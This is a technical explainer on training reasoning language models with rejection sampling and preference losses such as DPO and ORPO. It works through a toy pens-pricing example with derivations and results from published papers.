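# Preference optimisation and rejection sampling for training language models to reason

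## What do preference optimisation and rejection sampling train in a reasoning model?

Rejection sampling and preference optimisation are two ways of training a language model to reason better, usually from its own attempts at problems. In rejection sampling, developers run the model several times on each problem, discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and train the model on the rest. In preference optimisation, they take two attempts at the same problem, label one preferred and the other rejected, and train the model so that the preferred one becomes more likely relative to the other. Both are part of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning is another post-training method, in which the model keeps producing new attempts during training and a score on each attempt guides the next update.

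All of these methods change the probabilities a model assigns to written solutions. The label normally depends only on the final answer, but the update applies to the whole solution. When a solution reaches the right answer through bad steps, the update reinforces those steps too.

### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. One token goes onto the end of the text and the cycle repeats until the response is complete, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. For a prompt x and a response y of n tokens:

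P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so log-probabilities add:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The natural logarithms of the token probabilities are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.693, and they sum to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. Logarithms are almost necessary for long responses. A thousand tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which is smaller than the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can represent, but the log-probability is about −105. The sum also has one term per token, so training on a response means training on each of its tokens.

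A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, consists of the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 5*, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 works through the candidates in its trace, adds up the primes and gets 77, then states its answer to the user. On harder problems a trace can run to thousands of tokens. It is doubtful whether the written steps reflect the computation inside the model. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, that the steps may be plausible rationalisations after the fact. Training acts on the text either way, so "better reasoning" in this literature mostly means text that ends in right answers more often.

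The simplest way to change these probabilities is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example responses. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the sum above with its sign reversed. In the three-token example, this loss is 1.02. If an update raises the last token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.55 and the response's probability rises to 0.58. Developers typically count only the response tokens in the loss and treat the prompt as context, as *WildTrace* (2026) notes. The examples can come from people, another model or the model itself. SFT trains the model to imitate all of them in the same way, including any with faulty steps.

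### Four ways to price twelve pens

Suppose we ask a model how much 12 pens cost if three cost $2. For simplicity, suppose it produces only four traces.

| Trace | Steps | Answer | Probability | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 pens make 4 groups of three; 4 × 2 | 8 | 0.40 | right |
| B | One pen costs 2/3 of a dollar; 12 × 2/3 | 8 | 0.15 | right |
| C | 12 pens make 4 groups of three; 4 + 2 | 6 | 0.35 | wrong |
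| D | 12 − 4, for no good reason | 8 | 0.10 | right |

A real model spreads its probability over a vast number of wordings, so each row stands for a family of similar solutions. In reinforcement learning terms, the four probabilities are the model's policy on this prompt. "Policy" here means the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses.

If A and C open with the same words, the model gives those words the same probability in both, and the traces differ only after "4 groups". There the model multiplies with probability 0.40/0.75, about 53%, and adds with probability 47%. To turn most C's into A's, training has to shift the model's choice at roughly one token.

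The last column shows the marks from a verifier, a program that marks a response right or wrong. For mathematics, it typically extracts the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box, and compares it with a known answer. For code, it runs unit tests. Lambert notes in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that tests can accept many different correct programs, so a verifier does not always need a single reference solution. On the pens problem, D is marked right by luck, because 12 − 4 happens to equal 8. C gets most of the way but then uses the wrong operation, so it is marked wrong, just as gibberish would be.

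*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on training from self-generated traces, explicitly assumes that traces leading to right answers are better than traces leading to wrong ones. This is plausible as an average over many problems, but it fails on D, and checking only the answer cannot detect the failure. The paper also treats the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of all the traces that could lead to it. For the answer 8, that sum is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.65. Training that aims only at right answers can raise this sum by moving probability from C to A, B or D, and it rewards all three moves equally.

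That 0.65 is also the model's pass@1 on this problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct; on a single problem it is the chance that k samples include a right one. Here it equals 1 − 0.35ᵏ, which is 0.88 for two samples and 0.985 for four. Outside a toy example nobody knows the true probabilities, so evaluators draw n responses, count the c correct ones and, by the formula in Lambert's lecture, estimate

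pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the proportion of k-sized subsets that contain no correct response. If 13 of 20 responses are correct, 21 of the 190 possible pairs contain only wrong responses, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/190, or about 0.89. Before any further training, the model almost always finds a right answer to the pens problem within four tries, so training can do little on this problem except make the model more reliable.

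A reference model is a frozen copy of an earlier model, often the one produced by SFT, that developers use to measure how much the policy has changed. If training raises A's probability from 0.40 to 0.50, the change is log(0.50/0.40), or +0.22; if it cuts C's from 0.35 to 0.20, the change is −0.56. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from an objective that penalises departures from the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which its reward signal is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

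On-policy data are responses sampled from the current policy, not from an earlier or different model. The preference-tuning literature often applies the term more loosely to anything sampled from the checkpoint where preference training started, even after many updates have changed the policy, according to *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook on the subject. In the strict sense, traces sampled when C had probability 0.35 are already slightly stale once C has fallen to 0.20.

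### One verifier, three uses

Reinforcement learning, preference optimisation and rejection sampling can all use the same right-or-wrong marks from a verifier, so the use of a verifier doesn't distinguish reinforcement learning from the other methods.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) keeps A, B and D and runs SFT on them. It discards C, so C does not appear in the loss.

A preference loss does use C, because it trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. The verifier's marks give three pairs, with A, B and D each preferred to C. They give no pair between A and D, because both answers are right, so a developer who wants the model to favour sound arithmetic over lucky subtraction needs that label from another source, such as a person or a second model that judges responses. The best-known preference loss, direct preference optimisation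 (DPO), widens the gap between the preferred and rejected log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) uses no reference model and adds a comparison of the two responses' odds to the SFT loss.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) turns the marks into scores of 1, 1, 0 and 1, updates the policy on them, and samples again from the updated policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, compares each response's score with those of the others sampled for the same prompt.

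Filtering is close to reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues observe that if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong traces contribute nothing to the standard policy-gradient update, so discarding them has the same effect. They describe their filter as an approximation to that update. It is approximate because they sample only the model's top choice at each token and take several gradient steps on the same batch.

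The methods differ mainly in what they do with wrong traces and how soon they sample new traces. The original form of DPO trains on a fixed dataset and samples nothing during training. Other methods fall between this and RLVR. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, for example, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 solutions per problem, trained on the resulting pairs, and repeated the cycle four times with the newest model each time.

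### From self-training to mixed pipelines

The chronology starts with STaR (2022), in which Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, write traces, kept those that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model about 30 times larger. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named a one-round version of this method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. DPO appeared the same year, but Rafailov and colleagues used it to fit human preferences and tested it on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. Preference methods at first did little for reasoning and sometimes hurt it. In 2024 Pang and colleagues used an answer check to pick the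 preferred and rejected traces and added an NLL term on the preferred one. This raised Llama-2-70B-Chat's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 55.6% to 81.6%. On the harder MATH benchmark they reached only 20.8%, whereas Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model less than half the size, scored 96.2% at the end of 2025.

Lambert and his co-workers coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in 2024 in their work on the Tülu 3 models, and OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek's R1 made the approach standard. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model using GRPO, without SFT. The reward depended on the final answer and the format, not on the content of the reasoning. Pass@1 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For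 R1, DeepSeek added a round of rejection sampling and SFT between two stages of reinforcement learning.

Since then most published recipes have combined the methods. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) gives the typical order as SFT, an optional DPO stage, then RLVR. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) followed this order in *Olmo 3* and report gains at every stage. The seven-billion-parameter version used about 2.3 million traces for SFT, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). For Mistral's small reasoning models, *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a different order, with SFT on traces first, then GRPO, and finally an online form of DPO that samples its pairs from the current policy. The developers remove the thinking before a reward model ranks the two responses,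 so the preference at that stage depends only on the part a user reads.

How much DPO still matters is debatable. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says it can produce a good model but not the best one, and suspects that laboratories with more engineers get better results with other methods. DPO is still used where answers are easy to check. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares SFT and DPO on formal logic problems that a solver program can check. DPO raised average accuracy and stability on every family of problems. At four billion parameters, the two versions both solved 7,213 problems at least once, while 25 were solved only by the DPO version and 8 only by the SFT version, so nearly all of DPO's advantage at that size came from solving the same problems more often.

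## How does rejection sampling turn correct answers into better reasoning?

Rejection sampling needs a model, a verifier and a set of problems with known answers. The procedure is a loop:

1. Sample one or more reasoning traces for each problem.
2. Check each final answer with the verifier.
3. Discard the traces that fail.
4. Remove near-duplicates from the rest, or cap the number of traces per problem.
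5. Fine-tune a model on what remains, using the ordinary SFT loss.
6. Return to step 1 with the new model, or stop.

The verifier checks only the answer, so any improvement in the reasoning must come from differences between the traces that pass and those that fail.

### Four versions of the loop

For STaR, Zelikman and colleagues generated one trace per problem by always choosing the model's most likely next token. On the pens problem this gives trace A, because grouping is the most likely opening and multiplying is the more likely next step. If adding were slightly more likely than multiplying, the only trace would be C, which is wrong, and the problem would drop out of the training set even though most random samples would still be right.

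For problems the model failed, they used a method they call rationalisation. They put the right answer in the prompt as a hint, asked for a trace leading to it, and removed the hint before training so that the example looked like an unaided solution. On CommonsenseQA, this raised the share of training problems with a usable trace from 69.7% to 86.7%, and the score from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, the hints supplied traces for only 0.5% of the problems, and the score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

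A hint can lead the model to work backwards from the answer. If the prompt already says that the pens cost $8, the model may write 12 − 4 simply because it equals 8. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) report in *Beyond Human Data* that rationalisation substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning in their preliminary experiments, and they left it out of their method.

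Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K's human-written solutions, then sampled 100 traces per problem rather than one, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random the sampling is). They discarded traces with a wrong answer or a false calculation, and kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. They then trained the original pre-trained model once on the human solutions and the surviving traces together. Compared with SFT on the human solutions alone, GSM8K accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% at seven billion parameters and from 43.0% to 49.1% at 13 billion.

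The 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing from rejection sampling. On average, 88.7 of its 100 samples per problem were correct, but they contained only 2.78 distinct solutions, compared with 5.25 for the smallest model. When Yuan and colleagues trained the smallest model on solutions pooled from several models, it reached 49.3% accuracy. The number of distinct correct solutions seems to matter more than the number of correct samples.

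Zelikman and colleagues had also tried random sampling, at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and found that it made their model worse because more traces reached the right answer through bad steps. Random sampling may have worked for Yuan and colleagues because they used stronger models that had already been trained on human solutions.

Singh and colleagues call their version ReST-EM. They sampled 32 traces per problem on MATH and 64 on APPS, a set of programming problems, and kept at most ten correct traces for each problem. In each round, they retrained the original PaLM 2 model instead of the previous round's model. The two approaches scored similarly on APPS, but restarting from the original model gave much better results on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data.

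Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) designed *RAFT* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human preferences, which typically required four models in memory at once. For each prompt, they drew K responses and kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest. They then fine-tuned the current model on the selected responses and repeated the process. Their language experiments used dialogue data about helpfulness and harmlessness, not reasoning problems. Later papers often use the name RAFT for the version with a verifier, which keeps every correct response.

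| Method | Model sampled | Attempts per problem | What survives | Model retrained | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | newest | 1, plus 1 with the answer shown | right answers | original | until accuracy levels off |
| RFT | SFT model | 100 | one right trace per equation list | original | 1 |
| ReST-EM | newest | 32 or 64 | up to 10 right traces | original | several |
| RAFT | newest | K | the highest-scoring response | newest | until reward levels off |

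### What one ideal round does

Write p(y) for the policy's probability of producing trace y on some problem, and r(y) for the verifier's mark, which is 1 or 0. Only traces with r(y) = 1 survive, so the survivors follow the distribution

q(y) = p(y) r(y) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) r(y)

Z is pass@1 on this problem, and q is the old policy conditioned on a right answer. SFT on samples from q minimises the average of −log p_new(y), and that average is smallest when p_new equals q. Given unlimited samples and a model flexible enough to fit them, one round therefore replaces the policy with q. On the pens problem, Z is 0.65:

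| Trace | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A (4 groups, 4 × 2) | 0.40 | 0.615 |
| B (unit price, 12 × 2/3) | 0.15 | 0.231 |
| C (4 groups, 4 + 2) | 0.35 | 0 |
| D (12 − 4) | 0.10 | 0.154 |

The round multiplies the probability of every trace that reaches the right answer by the same factor, 1/0.65 or about 1.54. It therefore doesn't favour one right solution over another, and the ratio of A to B stays at 8 to 3. The unsound trace D gains as much as the sound ones. It still accounts for 15.4% of the right answers, but the model now produces it in 15.4% of all attempts instead of 10%. A later section covers the harm this can do.

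So far this concerns whole traces. The conditioning also reaches each step, and this is how a mark on the answer can improve the reasoning. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a step is its old probability multiplied by

(chance of success after taking the step) / (chance of success before taking it)

After the words "4 groups", the model succeeds 53% of the time. It always succeeds if it multiplies and always fails if it adds, so rejection sampling raises the probability of multiplying from 53% to 100% and lowers the probability of adding to zero. On real problems, few steps completely determine the outcome, but steps that tend to lead to right answers still become more likely, and other steps less likely, without anyone having to label them.

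Rejection sampling assigns credit to individual steps only crudely, though. The opening step "12 pens make 4 groups" is correct, but its probability falls from 0.75 to 0.615 because the old policy so often made a mistake at the next step. A step's gain depends on what the current model does afterwards, which doesn't always reflect whether the step is correct.

The two halves of the round match expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the trace, since the dataset gives only problems and answers. The expectation step finds q, and the maximisation step fits the model to it. Singh and colleagues derive the connection from a lower bound. For any distribution q that puts all its weight on right traces, the bound simplifies to

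log Z ≥ −KL(q ‖ p)

KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the old policy, p. The two sides are equal when q is the conditioned distribution, and on the pens problem both are −0.43. The conditioned distribution is therefore the closest to the old policy among all distributions that always answer correctly. If both steps are exact, the sum of log Z over the training problems can't fall from one round to the next. This guarantee doesn't cover new problems or whether the reasoning steps are sound.

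Rejection sampling may work partly because it keeps the model close to its old policy. Singh and colleagues trained a model on one solution to each of about 5,000 MATH problems, using either human-written solutions or ones sampled from the model. The model's own solutions gave better results, and they suggest this is because those solutions are closer to what the model already writes.

The derivation implies that a second ideal round on the pens problem would change nothing, because no wrong traces would remain after the first. Further rounds can still help in practice, because real rounds are far from ideal and training on some problems can help the model solve others. On MATH, Singh and colleagues compared repeated rounds with a single round that used three times as many solutions per problem. The single round scored 40.3%, against 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three.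 These differences are small, and on APPS a second round lowered test scores even as training scores kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only 2,342 training problems.

Some practical steps deliberately depart from the ideal. Given enough samples for the pens problem, Yuan and colleagues' filter would keep one copy each of A, B and D, because their equations differ. Each would then have a target probability of one third, instead of 0.615, 0.231 and 0.154 respectively. Removing duplicates protects rare solutions, but here it also gives D, which reaches the right answer by luck, more than three times its weight under the old policy. The calculation check wouldn't remove D, because 12 − 4 is 8.

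STaR's use of hints is a less deliberate departure from the ideal. The distribution q describes successful traces that the model would have written unaided. A model that sees the answer in its prompt writes from a different distribution, as Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*.

### Why easy problems take over the training set

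Suppose developers draw 20 traces for the pens problem and 20 for a harder problem that the model solves 5% of the time. On average, the filter keeps 13 traces for the pens problem and one for the harder problem. The pens problem then supplies about 93% of the training examples, and there is a 36% chance that the harder problem supplies none.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in a public dataset built by rejection sampling from the MATH training problems. The hardest of MATH's five levels has the most problems in the original set, but the sampled version was missing over half of them, and only 10.5% of its responses came from that level. The models could solve such problems. With enough attempts, DeepSeekMath models found a right answer to more than 99% of the problems in a 500-problem MATH test set.

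Whether this imbalance is a mistake depends on the goal. If developers pool all the surviving traces, each problem's weight is proportional to Z, and the update raises average accuracy, the mean of Z. EM instead raises the sum of log Z, which gives each problem's surviving traces the same total weight, however rare they are. Raising a pass rate from 5% to 10% adds as much to that sum as raising one from 50% to 100%. Average accuracy is a reasonable target, but the model has little left to learn from problems it already solves.

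The simplest remedy is to cap the number of traces kept per problem. ReST-EM's limit of ten would cut the pens problem from 13 traces to ten, but it can't produce more traces for the harder one. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead samples more attempts at the problems the model fails to solve. In one setting, it samples two attempts at every problem, ten more at those still unsolved, and then a hundred at those that remain.

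Yao and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed number of samples so that training gets the most reliable signal. They want equal weight for each problem, which means that a hard problem with one surviving trace has its whole contribution resting on that trace. The result is a noisy gradient, the direction in which training changes the model. For problem i, with pass rate Zᵢ and nᵢ samples, they bound the variance by

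Σ Gᵢ² / (Zᵢ nᵢ)

Here Gᵢ measures the typical size of the gradient from a right trace on that problem. For a fixed total number of samples, the bound is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to Gᵢ/√Zᵢ, so harder problems get more attempts. Taken literally, this rule would pour samples into problems that are hopeless or have a wrong reference answer. They therefore add a correction, which with the settings in their experiments gives

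nᵢ ∝ Gᵢ / √(Zᵢ + 0.001/Zᵢ)

If G is the same for both problems in the example, the 40 samples now split into about 10 for the pens problem and 30 for the harder one, and the expected numbers of surviving traces become 6.5 and 1.5. The allocation peaks at a pass rate of about 3% and falls at lower pass rates, so a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts gets fewer samples than the pens problem.

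Nobody knows Z or G beforehand, so Yao and colleagues estimate both from a trial batch for each problem, allocate the main budget, and repeat the estimate every ten updates. But with eight trial samples, a problem with a 5% pass rate has a 66% chance of producing no correct answer, and the formula then gives it none of the main budget. With 32 trial samples, the chance is 19%.

They tested the scheme on two Qwen2.5-Math models, using a variant of RAFT that limits how far each update can move the policy. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters rose from 36.4% with equal sampling to 39.6%. At seven billion it hardly changed, and both figures round to 49.1%. They also report that the smaller model trained two to four times faster, but they measure this in update steps. The twofold speed-up used eight trial samples per problem in addition to an average of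 eight for training. Unless the trial samples also served as training data, the reduction in generated text was probably small.

There is therefore decent evidence for reallocation in one small model, but little beyond it. The underlying bias is much better established, because it follows mathematically from how the filter works and is clear in real data.

### Rejection sampling in current pipelines

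Large developers now tend to use rejection sampling between other training stages, to build a dataset from the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this twice for R1. It first sampled R1-Zero on thousands of prompts, kept the traces with correct answers and a readable format, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them. Training on the rewritten traces gave R1 a cleaner style before its own reinforcement learning.

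The second use was much larger. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers sampled several responses per prompt from the checkpoint produced by the first reinforcement learning stage and kept only the correct ones. When a simple rule couldn't mark an answer, they had DeepSeek-V3 compare it with the reference. They also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and they added about 200,000 for other tasks such as writing and translation. The reasoning examples included 395,285 in mathematics and 211,129 in code, but only about 10,000 each in science and logic. The full set averages 5,355 tokens per example, or roughly 4.3 billion tokens in total.

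The gains at this stage were uneven. Between the checkpoints before and after it, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.1% on AIME 2024, fell from 95.9% to 95.4% on MATH-500, and rose from 25.6% to 44.8% on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test. DeepSeek credits the Aider-Polyglot gain to the added general and engineering data, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the filtered reasoning traces. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B among the other models that have followed this recipe.

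A more recent pipeline is designed to screen the reasoning as well as the answer. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (Tencent, July 2026) describes a model that processes images and text for robots and other physical agents. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the developers sampled four traces per query and kept those whose final answer passed the check that had served as the reward. A second language model judged whether each trace was coherent, free of repetition and grounded in the image, and rejected weak or shortcut reasoning. Finally, the developers favoured queries on which the surviving traces agreed about the answer. About one million examples remained.

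A perfect critic would reject D on the pens problem, and the ideal target would become 0.727 for A and 0.273 for B. The critic changes the condition from "right answer" to "right answer by an acceptable route". A real critic makes mistakes, however, and the fine-tuned model will inherit them. The agreement filter is less helpful on this problem because D gives the same answer as A and B. The filter also probably favours easier queries, which is the opposite of what Yao and colleagues are trying to do.

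Tencent's developers trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on these traces, along with examples that give only an answer. They did not continue from the reinforcement-learned model because they considered its range of behaviour too narrow. They reported that one pass of this cycle was enough, and followed it with a second stage of reinforcement learning. The finished model averaged 65.6% on 38 benchmarks, against 61.2% for Qwen3.6-A3B, which has a similar number of active parameters. That comparison covers the whole pipeline, so it doesn't isolate the critic's contribution.

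### What the filter throws away

The filter discards 35% of the attempts on the pens problem and 95% on a problem with a 5% pass rate, but generating the discarded attempts still takes compute. If every attempt at a problem fails, the problem contributes nothing to training. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop eventually stopped solving new problems for this reason, so they introduced the hints to help it solve more.

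A model that trains only on its successes also gets no examples of when it is likely to be wrong. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, describes STaR as often improving accuracy while greatly worsening calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The loss of variety among the remaining solutions is a separate problem, discussed further in the comparison with reinforcement learning.

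One response is to put the failures back into the training text. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) build examples that contain selected wrong traces, then a prompt to reflect, then a correct trace. They include more failures where the errors are frequent and varied, and use ordinary RFT where the errors are uninformative. They report consistent gains over RFT on several mathematics benchmarks, with the largest on hard problems and long solutions, so at least some of the wrong traces that RFT discards are useful for training.

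Wrong traces can be informative even without rewriting. C adds after "4 groups". Fine-tuning on A makes that addition less likely only indirectly, by raising the probability of A's next token when the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one. A loss that includes both A and C can lower the probability of that addition directly.

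## How do losses on preferred and rejected responses work?

The simplest way to train on a preference pair is to increase the gap between the preferred response's log-probability and the rejected one's without limit. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive update of this kind can make a model produce degenerate text. Current losses restrain this increase in different ways. DPO, the usual starting point, is derived from a reinforcement learning problem that has an exact solution in theory.

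### Deriving DPO

Suppose each response y to a prompt has a reward r(y), a single number for its quality. Nobody observes the reward, only which of two responses a judge prefers. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952, connects the two:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Its inverse is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), so the log-odds that y₁ beats y₂ equal the difference between their rewards. If y₁'s reward is higher by 0, 1 or 3, its chance of winning is 50%, 73% or 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from a judge who perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever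 response seems better.

The second ingredient is the goal. Reinforcement learning from preferences looks for the policy π that earns a high average reward without moving far from the reference model π_ref:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the divergence from the last section, and β sets the price of departing from the reference model. The best possible policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

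The policy π* multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective.

On the pens problem, let the reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and take the original probabilities as the reference model. With β = 1, Z is 2.117. Trace A rises from 0.40 to 0.514, B from 0.15 to 0.193 and D from 0.10 to 0.128, while C falls from 0.35 to 0.165. With β = 0.1, C falls to about 0.00002, and the other three have almost exactly the probabilities that an ideal round of rejection sampling would give them. As the penalty goes to zero, the solution approaches the result of ideal rejection sampling.

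Four traces make Z easy to compute. A real model would need a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3, there are already 2 × 10¹⁵ responses of three tokens. DPO avoids the sum. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

With β = 1, the reward is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for A and −0.75 + 0.75 = 0 for C. The Z term, 0.75, is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. The difference between A and C is 0.25 − (−0.75) = 1, and computing it requires only the probabilities of those two traces.

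The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of π*, and to choose it so that the observed preferences are as probable as possible. Write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one (the winner and the loser), and u for a response's log-ratio, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The DPO loss on one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ(β(u_w − u_l))

The loss needs no separate reward model, because the reward is computed from the policy itself as β times the log-ratio. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the data cover every response, the policy that minimises this loss also solves the original reinforcement learning problem. Real data cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so this equivalence is more a motivation for the loss than a guarantee about trained models.

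### The loss fixes only the gap

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has moved a pair's log-ratios to +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred response is then 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one is a twentieth as likely. The margin, β(u_w − u_l), is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The model's implied probability that the preferred response wins is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

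If the log-ratios are instead −5 and −10, the preferred response has become 148 times less likely than it was, and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely. The gap is still 5, so the margin is still 0.5 and the loss is still 0.474. The probability lost by both responses has gone to other responses, which the pair gives no information about. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that DPO limits how far the ratio of two responses' probabilities can move from its reference value, but not how far either probability can move. Adding an NLL term on the preferred response, as Pang and colleagues did, makes the loss higher in this second case than in the first. A later section covers how often the preferred response loses probability in practice.

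The loss also doesn't require the preferred response to become more likely than the rejected one. If the reference model makes the rejected response e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely as the preferred one, a gap of 5 still leaves it e³ (about 20) times as likely. This is common in practice. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) trained models with DPO on chat data and compared the average log-probability per token of the two responses in each training pair. The preferred response had the higher average in only about half of the pairs.

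### A weight that shrinks as the model learns

Training follows the gradient, which for one pair with margin m is

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)]

The bracketed term pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, with equal weight. The factor σ(−m) is the model's implied probability that the rejected response wins, so it measures how wrong the model is about the pair. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, with a margin of −2, the factor is 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model hasn't yet learned. The factor never reaches zero, so training always puts some pressure on the model to widen the margin.

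Traces A and C open with the same text in the same context, so the DPO gradients for that text cancel in the bracket, leaving only the gradients from the choice between multiplying and adding onward. An ideal round of rejection sampling made this sound opening less likely, but the DPO pair has no direct effect on its probability.

The loss is a poor measure of how well the model now solves the problem. If the whole gap of 5 between A and C comes from the choice after "4 groups", the probability of multiplying there has risen from 53% to 99.4%. The model now almost never makes the mistake, but the loss has only fallen from 0.693 to 0.474, and the weight is still three quarters of its initial value.

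### ORPO and the other log-odds

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) proposed ORPO to address a side effect of SFT. When they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset, the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose too. Nothing in the SFT loss specifically lowers the probability of the rejected response, and the two responses often have a lot in common. Training on A could raise the probability of C in the same way, by making their shared opening more likely.

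ORPO first defines a length-normalised probability, which for a response of n tokens is

p(y) = exp((1/n) log P(y | x))

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The odds of the response are p(y)/(1 − p(y)), and the loss is

L_ORPO = −log p(y_w) − λ log σ(log[odds(y_w)/odds(y_l)])

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response, averaged over its tokens. The second term, weighted by λ, compares the preferred and rejected responses.

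Suppose the mean token probabilities are 0.8 for the preferred response and 0.7 for the rejected one. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Their ratio is 1.71, its logarithm is 0.539, and the comparison term is −log σ(0.539) = 0.46. The SFT term is −log 0.8 = 0.22. Hong and colleagues used values of λ from 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models, and at 0.1 the comparison adds only 0.046 to the loss. SFT also dominates the gradient. It supplies 1 of the total upward push of about 1.18 on the preferred response's mean log-probability, and the downward push on the rejected response's is 0.12. At these settings, ORPO is mostly SFT with a light penalty on the rejected response.

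Both DPO and ORPO use log-odds, but of different events. DPO uses the log-odds that one response is preferred to the other, which were 0.5 in the earlier example. ORPO uses the log-odds that the model generates a particular response rather than any other. Each response has its own odds, and the loss compares the two.

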